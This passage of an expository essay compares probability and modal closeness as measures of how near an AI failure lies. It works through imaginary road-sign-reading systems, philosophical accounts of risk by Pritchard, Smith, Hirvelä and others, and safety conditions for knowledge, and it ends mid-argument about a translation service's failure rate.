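# Modal closeness and probability as measures of how near an AI failure lies

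## What it means for an AI failure to be near

Probability and modal closeness are two measures of how near an AI failure is. A failure is near in probability if it is likely to happen when people use the system, and modally close if very little would have to differ from the way things actually are for it to happen. Philosophers use "modal" to describe anything to do with what could or could not be the case. The two measures mostly agree, but when they disagree, a regulator deciding whether a system may go on sale can reach opposite verdicts on the same product, depending on which measure the regulator uses.

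### Inputs, failures and patterns of use

Some cars have software that reads road signs through a camera. An input is what such a system receives on one occasion of use, in this case a single photograph of a sign. The system fails on an input when its output breaks the requirement it exists to meet, for example when the sign shows 30 and the software reports 80. Its failure region is the set of all photographs it would get wrong, including those that no camera will ever take. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) call this region the error set and use it to define a measure of modal closeness and a measure of probability.

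A failure here means a wrong output, which does not always lead to an accident. If a car's AI model misreads a road sign, for example, the driver may have seen the sign herself. Zhao (2025) argues in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups, fail-safes and human oversight, so nobody can judge it from the AI model alone.

The deployment distribution describes how often each kind of input or situation reaches the system in actual use. Clean signs in daylight make up most of what the car's camera captures, and snow-crusted signs make up very little, though more in Norway than in Spain. Software engineers have an older name for this distribution, the operational profile, which *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) defines as a probability distribution over the whole range of possible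 inputs. Moving the car from Spain to Norway changes the deployment distribution but not the failure region, which is a property of the software. The software will misread exactly the same photographs as before, but it will receive them at a different rate.

Certification is a decision by a developer, an assessor or a regulator that people may use a system for a stated purpose. In a driving test, for example, an examiner watches less than an hour of driving and then decides that the candidate may drive alone for years, on roads and in weather that the test did not include.

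### Possible worlds and their order

Closeness requires the concept of a possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* begins with Anne at her desk while her husband is on the phone in the next room. Her situation is part of a larger one, the house, which is part of a still larger one, and so on up to the actual world, which includes everything there is. Things could have gone differently in small ways (the phone does not ring) or large ones (an army loses a battle that it in fact won). Each complete way that things are or could have been is a possible world.

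Some of these worlds are much more like the actual one than others. An essay on risk in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of a worn-out car. The car would break down if just one part that is already close to failing did fail, so a world with a breakdown is close by, and the essay calls the breakdown an "easy" possibility. It calls an Olympic 100 metres win by its middle-aged author a "hard" possibility, because a great deal would have to change for that to happen, which makes that world remote.

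Both examples fit probability as well, since the breakdown is likely and the medal is not. The essay's more telling case is Alex Honnold's climb of the rock face of El Capitan without ropes. Given his skill and preparation, a fall was unlikely, but it was an easy possibility throughout because one misplaced foot would have been enough. A lottery win is likewise improbable but easily possible. Duncan Pritchard, the philosopher who has done most to build a theory of risk on such cases, orders possible worlds by how much the actual world would need to change to reach them. *Three conceptions of risk* explains that, on his account, the risk of an event depends only on the closest world in which it happens, regardless of how many other worlds contain it.

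Similarity is too vague to define closeness on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) points out that New York and San Francisco are alike in cost of living but not in topography. Which comparison is right depends on its purpose, so a claim that a failure is close is incomplete until it specifies the respects in which worlds have to be alike. Probability has a similar gap, because a failure probability is meaningless without a deployment distribution, but engineers can at least estimate that distribution by counting.

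### A sum and a minimum

For an AI system there is a convenient stand-in for the similarity of worlds, namely the similarity of inputs. A world in which the photograph of the sign came out a shade darker is, on the face of it, a world much like this one. The step from inputs to worlds is open to challenge, but it gives closeness a number. Write D(x) for the chance that a use of the system brings input x, E for the failure region, and d(x, e) for the size of the change that turns input x into input e, under some stated measure. Then:

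failure probability = the sum of D(x) over every x in E

distance to failure from x = the smallest value of d(x, e) over every e in E

The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all failing inputs, however far they lie from ordinary use. The distance to failure depends only on the nearest failing input.

Which of two repairs is better can depend on whether closeness to failure is measured by probability or by distance. For example, a hospital keeps medicines in a fridge at 5 degrees, and software checks the temperature and raises an alarm if it climbs. The software crashes at readings of 7, 14 and 15 degrees. A reading of 7 turns up once in 10,000 checks. Readings of 14 and 15, which occur when someone leaves the door open, turn up four and five times in 10,000. The failure probability is therefore 10 in 10,000, and the distance from the ordinary reading to the nearest failure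 is 2 degrees. A programmer has time for only one repair. If she fixes the crashes at 14 and 15 degrees, the failure probability falls to 1 in 10,000, but the distance stays at 2 degrees. If she fixes the crash at 7 degrees instead, the failure probability falls only to 9 in 10,000, but the distance rises to 9 degrees.

Distance to failure is defined for a single input, but a certificate covers a whole system. Ford and colleagues connect the two by fixing a margin and asking how probable it is that an ordinary input lies further than that margin from every error. One minus this probability is the share of ordinary inputs that have a failure within the margin. This share is the probability of being near a failure, not the probability of failing. For example, every walker on a cliff path may pass within a metre of the edge, while only one in a decade falls. The share can never be smaller than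 the failure probability, since an input that fails is at distance zero from a failure, but the definitions allow it to be far larger.

The same contrast appears in research on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. In Zhao's summary, researchers in the worst-case tradition check whether a failing input exists within a given distance, or find how large a distance contains none. In newer probabilistic work, researchers estimate what proportion of nearby inputs fail when the changes are random. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends this to a failure probability for the whole system by dividing the input space into small cells, estimating how often the classifier errs in each, and weighting each cell by how often users' inputs will fall in it.

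Developers can improve one of these properties and neglect the other. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models across seven sets of images. Adversarial training, which trains a model on the most damaging small changes an attack can find, generally improved resistance to both the worst nearby change and random ones, but somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Methods that targeted only random changes kept accuracy high and resisted those changes well, but sacrificed resistance to the worst one. These results concern small alterations to test images, not failures in use, but they show that a good score on one kind of resistance doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

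Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five technical meanings of "risk", none of which is closeness. He reports that engineers mostly use two of them, both based on probability: the probability of an unwanted event, and that probability multiplied by how bad the event would be.

### System A and System B

Two imaginary systems that read road signs show the disagreement most clearly. Every misreading is equally harmful, so the systems differ only in the number and position of their failures.

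System A fails once in 10,000 uses, and only in conditions unlike ordinary use, such as a sign half buried in snow at night. It still reads an ordinary photograph correctly after any change of a few per cent.

System B fails once in a billion uses. It copes with snow, darkness and mud. Yet almost every ordinary photograph could be altered by no more than 3 per cent (measured, for instance, as the total change in pixel brightness as a share of total brightness) in some particular way that would make the system misread the sign. These alterations are so specific that dirt, weather and camera noise almost never produce one. Such a system is less contrived than it sounds. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) demonstrates, for a simple geometric case, that a failure region can have a tiny probability and still lie close to most inputs.

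| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Average failures at a million uses a day | about 100 a day | about 1 in 1,000 days |
| Ordinary inputs with a failure within a 3 per cent change | almost none | almost all |
| Better system by failure probability | | ✓ |
| Better system by closeness | ✓ | |

At a million uses a day, System A fails once in 10,000 uses, or about 100 times a day, and System B fails once in a billion uses, or about once every 1,000 days on average. Over ten years, System A would misread about 365,000 signs and System B three or four. If System B's failures are independent of one another, it has about a 69 per cent chance of having none in a given year.

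System A is 100,000 times more likely to fail than System B, but System B is worse when measured by closeness, because nearly every time it reads a sign correctly, a slightly different photograph would have made it fail.

The 100 failures a day are an average. System A's failures depend on unusual conditions, so they would probably come in bunches, with none for weeks and then thousands in one snowstorm. For a driver in that storm, a failure of System A is near by both measures. The ranking by closeness starts from an ordinary input, and a different starting point can reverse it. The figures for System B also assume that its inputs come from the deployment distribution (ordinary roads and ordinary cameras) and not from an adversary, who chooses inputs to make the system fail.

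### A safe system and a safe belief

The word "safe" has a second use in the theory of knowledge, and the arguments for closeness rely heavily on that use. Asking which of the two systems is safe would therefore be ambiguous here.

Bertrand Russell's stopped clock is the standard illustration. Someone looks at a clock that shows noon and believes that it is noon. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, and if she had looked a few minutes sooner or later, she would have formed a false belief in the same way. Most people hesitate to say that she knew the time. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the views of Timothy Williamson, Ernest Sosa and Pritchard, who explain this hesitation by proposing that a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it. A belief that meets this condition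 is called safe. In its simplest form, the condition requires that the belief is not false in any close world where she forms it the same way.

Whether a system is safe is a different question from whether someone's belief that it is safe could easily have been wrong. Suppose a lift inspector passes a lift after reading the maintenance log of the building next door. The lift happens to be safe, so his belief that it is safe is true. But the belief is not a safe one, because it could easily have been wrong: the same method would have passed a lift with a frayed cable. A colleague who examines another lift thoroughly and finds a frayed cable has a safe belief that the lift is dangerous.

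The two questions are easy to confuse with System B. If an assessor believes from the statistics alone that System B will read the next sign correctly, her belief could easily have been false, since a slightly different photograph would have made it so. Suppose she believes instead that System B misreads fewer than one sign in ten million. She would still be right in the close world where the software misreads the next sign, because its failure probability there is still one in a billion. Her belief about the rate could easily have been false for reasons that concern her evidence, for example if her test photographs all came from one sunny town and the software coped elsewhere only by luck. The 3 per cent has no bearing on those reasons.

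## The argument that risk is closeness, and the objections to it

Pritchard holds that the risk of an event is its closeness, and that probability is usually a good guide to risk but sometimes misleads. Someone can measure how close a failure is without accepting this view, and still think that its risk is simply its probability. If Pritchard is right, System B is riskier than System A each time it reads an ordinary sign, although it fails 100,000 times less often.

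### Two bombs and a lottery nobody wants to win

Pritchard (2015), in *Risk*, argues that the standard probabilistic account misses one kind of risk. His main evidence is a pair of imaginary cases. In both, an evil scientist has hidden a bomb in a populated area, where nobody can find it in time. The lottery bomb explodes only if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw, and the odds against that are 14 million to one. The racehorse bomb explodes only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds against this combination are also 14 million to one.

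If risk is probability, the people living nearby have no reason to prefer one bomb to the other. Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is clearly riskier and they should prefer the racehorse bomb. The lottery bomb would go off if a few coloured balls fell differently, but a lot about the world would have to change for the racehorse bomb to go off.

Pritchard (2022), in *In defence of the modal account of legal risk*, adds a lottery that everyone has to enter and whose winner dies a gruesome death. Each entrant's chance of dying is tiny, but Pritchard counts every entrant as at high risk because any ticket could easily win. Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, points out that the number of tickets makes no difference on this account, so an entrant with one ticket in a billion is at the same risk as an entrant with one in a thousand.

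The philosopher Martin Smith gives a case with more moral force in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026). One revolver in a huge pile holds a single bullet, and the rest are empty. A man picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at an innocent person's head and pulls the trigger. A bystander may use force to stop him, and he deserves punishment even if the gun doesn't fire. Yet if the pile is large enough, the victim's chance of dying is no greater than on a car journey. Smith thinks the natural explanation is that the man exposes his victim to a high risk. A defender of probability can instead explain the case by pointing out that car journeys take people where they need to go, while this man endangers a stranger for nothing. The case shows that a low probability doesn't excuse the man, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

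Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, give the modal account, as philosophers call Pritchard's view, a formal definition. One event is riskier than another if and only if the closest world in which it happens is closer to the actual world than any world in which the other happens. If c(p) is the distance from the actual world to the nearest world in which p happens, then:

p is riskier than q if and only if c(p) < c(q)

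This is a minimum, like the distance to failure. Pritchard compares only events that are about equally bad, so his definition leaves out severity. On his scale, events that actually happen have the highest risk and impossible events have none.

If similar photographs make for similar worlds, System B is riskier than System A at any ordinary sign that both read correctly. But the ranking can change for a different event, such as a system misreading at least one sign this year. System A will misread about 36,500, so the event happens in the actual world, and no world is closer than that. System B will probably misread none, in which case its nearest misreading is close but not actual. By the same definition, System A is riskier over the year, even though System B is riskier at almost every sign.

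### Do people judge risk by closeness?

Pritchard's argument depends on other people sharing his judgement about the bombs. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, described both bombs to 105 people in the UK and asked which they preferred. The most common answer was the racehorse bomb, ahead of the lottery bomb and no preference. But when asked about risk, a majority said the two bombs were equally risky, and only about one in three said the lottery bomb was riskier. The survey gives Pritchard little support, though it was small and gave the same odds for both bombs just before asking about risk, which may have encouraged people to answer "equal".

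Ebert and his co-authors also explain how someone could prefer the racehorse bomb while thinking of risk as probability. It is easier to imagine six numbers coming up than to imagine the Queen breaking into Polish, and psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the chance of things that are easy to imagine. People may also not believe the odds. A bookmaker quoted the researchers 5,000 to 1 against a ten-goal win much like the one in the story. If all three events are that unlikely and independent, the racehorse bomb has about one chance in 125 billion of exploding, making it roughly 9,000 times less likely to explode than the lottery bomb. Anyone who senses this has a probabilistic reason to prefer it.

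Hirvelä and Paterson reply that people usually rely on mental shortcuts when they lack facts, whereas here they know the probabilities are equal and the lottery bomb still seems riskier. This is a fair answer to the point about imagination but not to the one about disbelief, because a reader can accept a stipulation for the sake of the story without believing it.

According to Ebert and colleagues, Adam Bricker (2018) argues that people's judgements of risk can "track different metrics given different initial conditions". If he is right, closeness may be one of the things people respond to, but we can't infer from their judgements that risk is closeness alone.

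### Every event that happens was at maximum risk

On the modal account, every event that happens was at the highest possible risk of happening, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world. Ebert and colleagues consider this the account's most serious difficulty. Suppose a woman is about to drill into a wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia and wonders about the risk that the wall contains asbestos. If it does, the risk is at its maximum. If it doesn't, the risk is lower. She cannot call the risk low without taking a view on whether the wall contains asbestos, which is what she doesn't know.

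The difficulty affects only judgements that a risk is low. Ebert and his co-authors accept that someone can call the lottery bomb high risk without any view on which numbers will come up, since every set of numbers comes up in some close world. But certificates usually rest on judgements of low risk. On the modal account, a regulator who says that System A is at low risk of misreading the next sign is committed to saying that System A will read it correctly.

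Pritchard answers that the actual risk depends on the facts, including whether the wall contains asbestos, while an assessment of risk depends on the information someone has. A careful assessment can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. The woman can use what she knows about the house to judge how close a world with asbestos is. Pritchard adds that if risk is an objective feature of the world, we should expect a gap between the actual risk and the best judgement of it.

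In *An objection to the modal account of risk*, Smith (2023) replies that the objection still stands. If "low risk" implies "no asbestos", the woman can reasonably judge that the risk is low only if she can reasonably judge that the wall is clear. But if she can judge that the wall is clear, she no longer needs a judgement about risk. She needs to be able to think "the risk is low, though there may be asbestos in there" and to act on that thought. Pritchard's distinction explains how a risk judgement can be reasonable but false, but it doesn't give her a judgement of this kind.

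Grossi instead argues that the consequence is true. Someone hit by a stray bullet was not safe from it, however unlikely the shot was, so if risk is the opposite of safety, that person was at risk. Grossi supports this with a rule that if one thing is true, and a second would be true if the first were, then the risk of the second is high. In his example, John has lived for more than a month in a house with enough nuclear waste buried in the garden to kill any resident within a month. John is at high risk of dying from the waste, whatever he believes about his garden. Grossi asks how the risk of there being waste could then be low. The rule also applies when the first thing and the second are the same, so it implies that everything true was at high risk of being so.

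Grossi needs a further step to show that all truths were at the same, maximum risk. He argues that two events have the same risk when each would happen if the other did. Any two events that actually happen meet this condition on the usual analysis of "would" in terms of similar worlds. So they all have the same risk as truths of logic, and nothing can be riskier than a truth of logic. Grossi concedes that the argument depends on that analysis. If statements about what would happen are about chances, as some philosophers now think, his rule concerns probabilistic risk instead.

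Hirvelä and Paterson support the objection with examples about dice. Suppose a fair die lands on 6. Most people would say that the risk of its landing on one of the numbers from 1 to 5 had been greater than the risk of its landing on 6. The modal account implies the opposite, because the die actually landed on 6. Or suppose someone throws a six-sided die and a twelve-sided die, will lose a lot of money on each die that lands on 1, and both do. The modal account implies that the two throws were equally risky.

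Hirvelä's *Metaphysics of risk and luck* describes a similar case, in which a lottery has a million tickets. Yen buys 999,999 of them, Triss buys the last one, and Triss wins. On the modal account, Yen's risk of losing was greater than Triss's, and buying almost every ticket did nothing to reduce Yen's risk.

Grossi replies that intuitions about dice and lotteries come from thinking about probability, which is a different kind of risk. He also supposes that Yen mortgaged her house to buy the tickets and has no other assets. Now that she has lost, the risk that she will lose the house is extremely high. Losing the lottery is the only reason she might lose the house, so it would be odd to say that the risk of losing the lottery was very low.

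This reply describes Yen's position after the draw. A bank deciding before the draw whether to lend her the money needs to know how likely she is to lose, which is one in a million. The bank would have been right to call the loan low risk, even though it went bad. A regulator is in the bank's position, because it certifies a product before anyone knows which uses will fail.

### What closeness leaves out

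The modal account also ignores some differences that seem to matter a great deal. Ebert and colleagues describe a third bomb, which explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up, at odds of about a billion to one against. Since this still requires only six balls to fall in the right way, the modal account gives the bomb the same risk as the original lottery bomb, and a higher risk than the racehorse bomb, which by stipulation is some 70 times more likely to explode. If the draw used five balls from a pool large enough to keep the odds worse than 14 million to one, the account would arguably make the bomb riskier than the original, because fewer balls would have to fall in the right way.

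The same problem arises for System B. If an engineer cut its failure rate from one in a million to one in a billion without moving any failure further from ordinary photographs, then on the modal account the risk at any ordinary sign would be no lower.

In *What's Wrong with Modal Conceptions of Luck and Risk*, Yang (2021) asks why anyone should care about closeness once they know the probability. Yang's best-known objection is that the modal account of luck hardly differs from the probabilistic one. On Pritchard's account, an event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but fails to happen in most nearby ones, and Yang argues that nobody can estimate that share of worlds without estimating a probability. Pritchard's account of risk doesn't count worlds, so Yang objects to it differently, arguing that assessing risk by closeness is "either unnecessary or trivial".

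Yang argues that guarding against a disaster's closeness is unnecessary when its probability is already very low. If people lived through 14 million draws with the lottery bomb, they could expect one explosion. An explosion would have been close in all the other draws too, but that closeness would have harmed nobody. Even if people do judge risk by closeness, this doesn't show that they should.

To argue for "trivial", Yang imagines a disaster with a probability of 0.7. One safeguard would bring the disaster closer but lower its probability to 0.5. Another would make it more remote and lower its probability to 0.1. The second safeguard is better, but only because 0.1 is less than 0.5. If the first safeguard lowered the probability to 0.0001 instead, people should choose it, even if it worked like a lottery in which disaster would follow if a few coloured balls came out differently. Replacing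 System A with System B is the same kind of choice, since it brings failure closer to ordinary use but makes it much rarer.

Engineers add backups to nuclear power stations whose main safety systems already rarely fail. Pritchard can cite this practice, but it is equally good evidence for both accounts, because a backup makes disaster less likely as well as more remote. A more promising reply is that Yang's decision-makers know the probabilities exactly. If they had only a rough idea of them, the argument would give them less reason to ignore closeness.

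### Risk as what would need no explanation

Ebert and colleagues propose a different account, which they call normic. It also ranks worlds, but by how normal they are. An event is normal in this sense if it would need no special explanation. Newton (2022), in *Epistemic anxiety and epistemic risk*, gives the example of Iain, who would normally be home by six. If he isn't, there must be some reason, such as heavy traffic or a stop for ice cream. The normic risk of an event depends on the most normal world in which it happens, among the worlds that fit the available evidence. The more normal that world is, the higher the risk.

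Rare events can be normal. If a particular set of lottery numbers came up, nobody would need to explain why, even though that result was very unlikely. An explanation would be needed if the weakest horse in the field won the Grand National by ten furlongs. The lottery bomb is therefore riskier on the normic account, as it is on Pritchard's. But the normic account avoids the asbestos problem, because abnormal things happen in the actual world all the time, so the woman with the drill can find asbestos and still have been right that the risk was low.

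The account also fits a common way of reasoning about risk. A commuter thinks the risk of her car breaking down is low and the risk of a traffic jam is low. Nothing else could delay her, so she concludes that the risk of being late is low. If risk is probability, she may be wrong, because small chances add up. On the normic and modal accounts she must be right, because any world in which she is late is a world with a breakdown or a jam. Ebert et al. call this checklist reasoning and find it in criminal courts, where the prosecution has to prove each element of theft beyond reasonable doubt, and nobody then calculates the combined chance of a mistake.

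Hirvelä and Paterson consider this a fault. Suppose one man loses a bet if a die lands on 6, and another loses if it lands on 5 or 6. The second man is more likely to lose, yet both accounts give the two men the same risk. Checklist reasoning would give an even odder result for System A. If each of its readings in a year carried a low normic risk of failure, the normic risk of at least one failure that year would also be low, despite the 36,500 misreadings.

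They raise another problem with a fair coin. Heads would be perfectly normal, so on the original normic account its risk is at the maximum, as high as the risk that the coin will land on either heads or tails. Smith fixes this by extending the scale. Imagine the possible worlds in nested spheres, with the most normal worlds in the smallest sphere and less normal ones added in each larger sphere. Then:

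normic risk of p = the number of spheres throughout which p is true − the number of spheres throughout which p is false

Heads is true in some of the most normal worlds and false in others, so it scores zero, the middle of the scale. The lottery bomb also scores zero. Smith argues that a score of zero is still a very high risk when lives are at stake, just as a probability of 0.5 would be.

On the new scale, high risks can build up. If a driver sets out with the fuel gauge near empty and a tyre that seems to be leaking, the risk that at least one thing will go wrong is greater than the risk of either, because a trouble-free journey would need two explanations. But the risk of rolling a 5 or a 6 on a die is still no greater than the risk of rolling a 5. Smith accepts this, arguing that although probabilities add up, insisting that every kind of risk must do so comes close to assuming that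 the normic account is false.

Hirvelä and Paterson's most awkward case for the normic account is dry spaghetti. A strand bent from both ends breaks into three or more pieces, not two. Someone who has snapped hundreds of strands knows the next one will do the same, but may still have no idea why. Because such a break calls for an explanation, the normic account gives it a low risk, even though she knows it will happen. Engineers can be in the same position with software if they know that a certain alteration to a photograph always makes the software misidentify it but can't explain why.

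That leaves it unclear how risky System B is on the normic account. Camera noise has to take some pattern, and the rare pattern that makes the software misread a sign may need no more explanation than any other. If so, a misreading is like a set of lottery numbers, and its risk is in the middle of the scale. But an engineer would ask what went wrong if the software misread a sign on a clear day, which suggests that the misreading is abnormal and its risk is low. System A is easier to place. On an ordinary road, it would take something like a sign half buried in snow to cause a misreading, so the risk is low, though it stops being low once a driver knows she is in a snowstorm. System B is therefore riskier than System A on an ordinary road if its misreadings are like lottery numbers, but may not be if they are abnormal.

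### Counting worlds and weighing them

Hirvelä and Paterson think that the other accounts fail because each looks at only one thing. Their unified account makes risk depend on how many possible worlds contain an event and also on how close those worlds are. Each world x gets a similarity score S(x), which is above 0 and no higher than 1, and the actual world scores 1. Then:

risk of p = the sum of S(x) over the worlds where p is true ÷ the sum of S(x) over all worlds

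Their example has five worlds, with scores of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 3. An event that happens only in the actual world has a risk of 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33, so an event no longer has maximum risk just because it happens. An event that happens only in the two worlds scoring 0.7 has a risk of 1.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.47. An event that happens only in the two most distant worlds has a risk of 0.6 ÷ 3, or 0.2, although it also happens in two of the five worlds.

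The account gives the expected answers about the dice and about Yen's tickets, because an event that happens in more worlds has a larger share of the total. It also measures how much riskier one event is than another. The modal account only ranks events, which doesn't much help someone who has to weigh a greater risk of a small loss against a smaller risk of a large one.

Smith answers that the unified account has the same weaknesses as the probabilistic one, because its risk scores obey all the rules of probability. In a fair lottery with n outcomes, exactly one outcome will happen and all are equally risky, so each must have a risk of 1/n, which is also its probability. The risk of the lottery bomb therefore equals its probability, and the same is true of the risk to the man facing the revolver. Giving extra weight to the actual world doesn't help, because if the bullet is actually in another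 chamber, that chamber takes a larger share of the total and the man's risk falls slightly below the probability that he is shot.

The unified account can still rank the lottery bomb above the racehorse bomb when the two are equally probable, because the racehorse bomb explodes only in distant worlds, which count for less. But if the lottery is large enough, the order reverses. Pritchard thought the lottery bomb would be riskier however large the lottery was, so the account supports his judgment about the example but not his general principle. Hirvelä and Paterson maintain that theirs is still a modal account because it requires closer worlds to have more weight, which the rules of probability do not require.

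For Systems A and B, the unified account will almost always give the same ranking as probability. Suppose the share of worlds in which each system fails matches its failure probability, and the average similarity of all worlds is the same for both systems. System A then fails in 100,000 times as many worlds. For System B to be riskier, the worlds in which it fails would need an average similarity score more than 100,000 times as high as that of the worlds in which System A fails. Since no score can be higher than 1, the worlds in which System A fails would have to average less than 0.00001. The account allows such a score, but it would be strangely low for a world that differs from this one only by a snowdrift.

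### More than one kind of risk

Pluralists hold that "risk" has more than one legitimate meaning. Ebert and colleagues accept probabilistic and normic risk but reject modal risk, mainly because of the asbestos case. Grossi accepts probabilistic and modal risk. Bricker, as Ebert and colleagues read him, seems to allow modal risk as one kind among others. If any of them is right, both sides of the disagreement about the two bombs may be correct, because they are answering different questions.

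Pluralism makes the counterexamples much weaker, because a case in which probability and closeness disagree no longer refutes either of them. Pluralism also weakens the argument for the unified account because, as Smith argues, a pluralist who already accepts probabilistic risk has little use for another measure that behaves so much like it.

Hirvelä and Paterson object that a pluralist has to say which kind of risk to use in a given case, and how to calculate the risk of a complicated event when its parts involve different kinds. Ebert and his co-authors recognise the first problem. They distinguish between applying a standard badly and applying the wrong standard, but leave open how to tell which standard is right.

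A pluralist regulator can say without contradiction that System B has a much lower probabilistic risk than System A but, at an ordinary sign, a higher modal risk. If the regulator can approve only one system, it still has to decide which kind of risk the certificate is meant to limit.

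## Knowledge as safety from error, and the problem of many small chances

A regulator who certifies a system ought to know that it will work. Under the safety condition of Sosa, Williamson and Pritchard, she knows this only if she could not easily have been wrong. The condition gives sensible results for a single use of the system, but it runs into difficulty with billions of uses that each have a tiny chance of failing.

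### What the safety condition requires

Sosa, Williamson and Pritchard define safety differently, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Sosa requires a belief to be true in every close world where the person forms it by the same method. Williamson also allows no exceptions, but for him a person lacks knowledge even if, in some close world, she uses a similar method to reach a similar belief that is false. Pritchard requires the belief to be true in all of the closest worlds but only in most of the others nearby. Dutant (2010), in *Two Notions Of Safety*, suspects that Pritchard's distinction merely renames the one between close worlds and distant ones.

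The method matters because people can reach the same belief in good ways and bad ones. In an example from 3:16am's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology*, someone sees that a man is sitting. In a close world the man is standing, and a liar tells her that he is sitting. She would be wrong in that world, but only because she trusted the liar instead of her eyes, so the mistake doesn't count against what she knows now.

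A belief that could not have been false can also fall short of knowledge if it comes from a bad method. Dutant imagines Primo, who adds up the digits of a number and calls the number prime if the total is prime. Shown 47, he gets 11 and correctly answers that 47 is prime. His belief is true in every possible world, but he doesn't know that 47 is prime, because he could easily have seen 49 instead. Its digits add up to 13, so he would have wrongly called it prime.

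Nobody has settled how finely to describe a method. If all looking counts as one method, a woman who sees a pencil on the desk in front of her doesn't know it is there, because she would get it wrong from a hundred metres away. Williamson therefore treats looking from nearby and looking from far away as different methods.

### A lottery ticket and a newspaper

Suzy has one ticket in a lottery with 14 million. The draw has taken place, and she believes, based only on the odds, that her ticket lost. She is right, but most people wouldn't say that she knows it. Then she reads the winning numbers in a newspaper, and now she knows. But newspapers probably misprint numbers more often than once in 14 million times, so she was more likely to be wrong after reading the paper than before. If knowledge were only a matter of high probability, she would have had a stronger claim to know before she read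 it.

Pritchard argues that Suzy's ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently, whereas a misprint would have had to get past several people whose job is to catch it. So her belief that the ticket lost is false in a close world if she relies on the odds, but not if she relies on the newspaper.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the fair objection that a glitch in the typesetting machine might be a smaller change to the world than seven balls dropping into the right seven slots. If closeness is the amount of physical change, nobody could learn anything from a newspaper. Pritchard needs another way to measure change, and it isn't obvious what that is.

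Making the lottery bigger doesn't help Suzy because, as Dutant points out, a belief that a ticket will lose could easily be false however low the odds of its winning. By the same reasoning, a low failure rate, whether one in a thousand or one in a billion, is never enough on its own for someone to know that the next use of a system will go right. They would need other grounds, such as an understanding of what would have to go wrong.

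### Small risk and no risk

Williamson (2009) argues in *Probability and Danger* that safety is modal and not probabilistic in structure. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, his argument starts from two ordinary inferences. If a man was shot, he was not safe from being shot. And if he was safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anyone else, he was safe from being shot.

Both inferences seem valid, but neither is valid if "safe" means "at small risk". A man at small risk of being shot may still be shot. Small risks also add up. If a hundred gunmen each have an independent 1 per cent chance of hitting him, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. Both inferences are valid if "safe" means that he is shot in no close world. The actual world is as close as any world can be, so if he was shot, he was not safe. And if, for each person, there is no close world where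 that person shoots him, then there is no close world where anyone does.

Safe beliefs combine in the same way. If each of a set of claims is true in every close world, then all of them are true together in every close world, whether the set contains two claims or a billion. By contrast, a hundred independent claims that are each 99 per cent probable have only a 37 per cent chance of all being true.

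Williamson adds that a person safely believes the combined claim only if she bases that belief on her safe beliefs in the parts. Someone who believes the same claim because she read it in a horoscope has no such basis.

It follows that a person could know something improbable, and Williamson accepts this for extreme cases. In one of his examples, someone gives the name "Lucky" to whichever ticket will win a lottery that has not yet been drawn. She knows that Lucky will win, although the ticket she has named has the same tiny chance as every other. The example is less worrying than it sounds because, as Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio (2009) point out about a similar case in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, the belief itself had no chance of being false. If a different person had won, the name would have referred to that person. They propose that nobody knows something if her belief has a low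 chance of turning out true, but they argue that it is hard to keep this rule without giving something else up.

### The marble argument

According to quantum mechanics, a dropped marble has a minute chance of tunnelling through the floor without damaging it. If everything with some chance of happening happened in a close world, nobody could know where a marble will land, or much else about the future. To avoid that result, anyone who accepts the safety condition has to treat some outcomes as remote even though they have a chance of happening. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio allow this. They need only the weaker principle that anything with a *high* chance of happening happens in some close world. It is hard to deny, for example, that a washing machine with a high chance of breaking down could easily break down.

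Their argument then goes as follows:

1. A huge number of people each drop a marble at the same moment. Each believes that her own marble will land on the floor, and we suppose that each of them knows it.
2. Since each person knows this, there is no close world in which her marble tunnels.
3. So there is no close world in which any of the marbles tunnels.
4. But with enough marbles, there is a high chance that at least one will tunnel.
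5. So there is a close world in which at least one marble tunnels, which contradicts step 3.

At least one of these people therefore doesn't know where her marble will land. They are all in the same position, so it would be arbitrary to say that only some of them know. But if none of them knows, then whether someone knows where her marble will land depends on how many strangers are dropping marbles elsewhere, which is absurd.

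The argument doesn't require anyone to combine beliefs, because each person believes only one thing. So denying that knowing many separate facts adds up to knowing them all doesn't answer it. The problem also isn't limited to the safety condition. In his *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, Williamson agrees that some of the central issues arise for all but the most extreme theories of knowledge.

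### Ten billion translations

The same argument works for an AI service. Suppose a service translates medicine labels for travellers. Three models translate each label, and the service gives a wrong translation only if all three go wrong at once. Each model goes wrong on one label in a thousand, independently of the others, so the service has a failure probability of one in a billion. Its users understand how this works and trust it for that reason. Suppose too that a wrong translation of any particular label is a remote possibility, like a marble tunnelling, because three separate things would have to go wrong. If p is the failure probability and n is the number of uses, and failures are independent:

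chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

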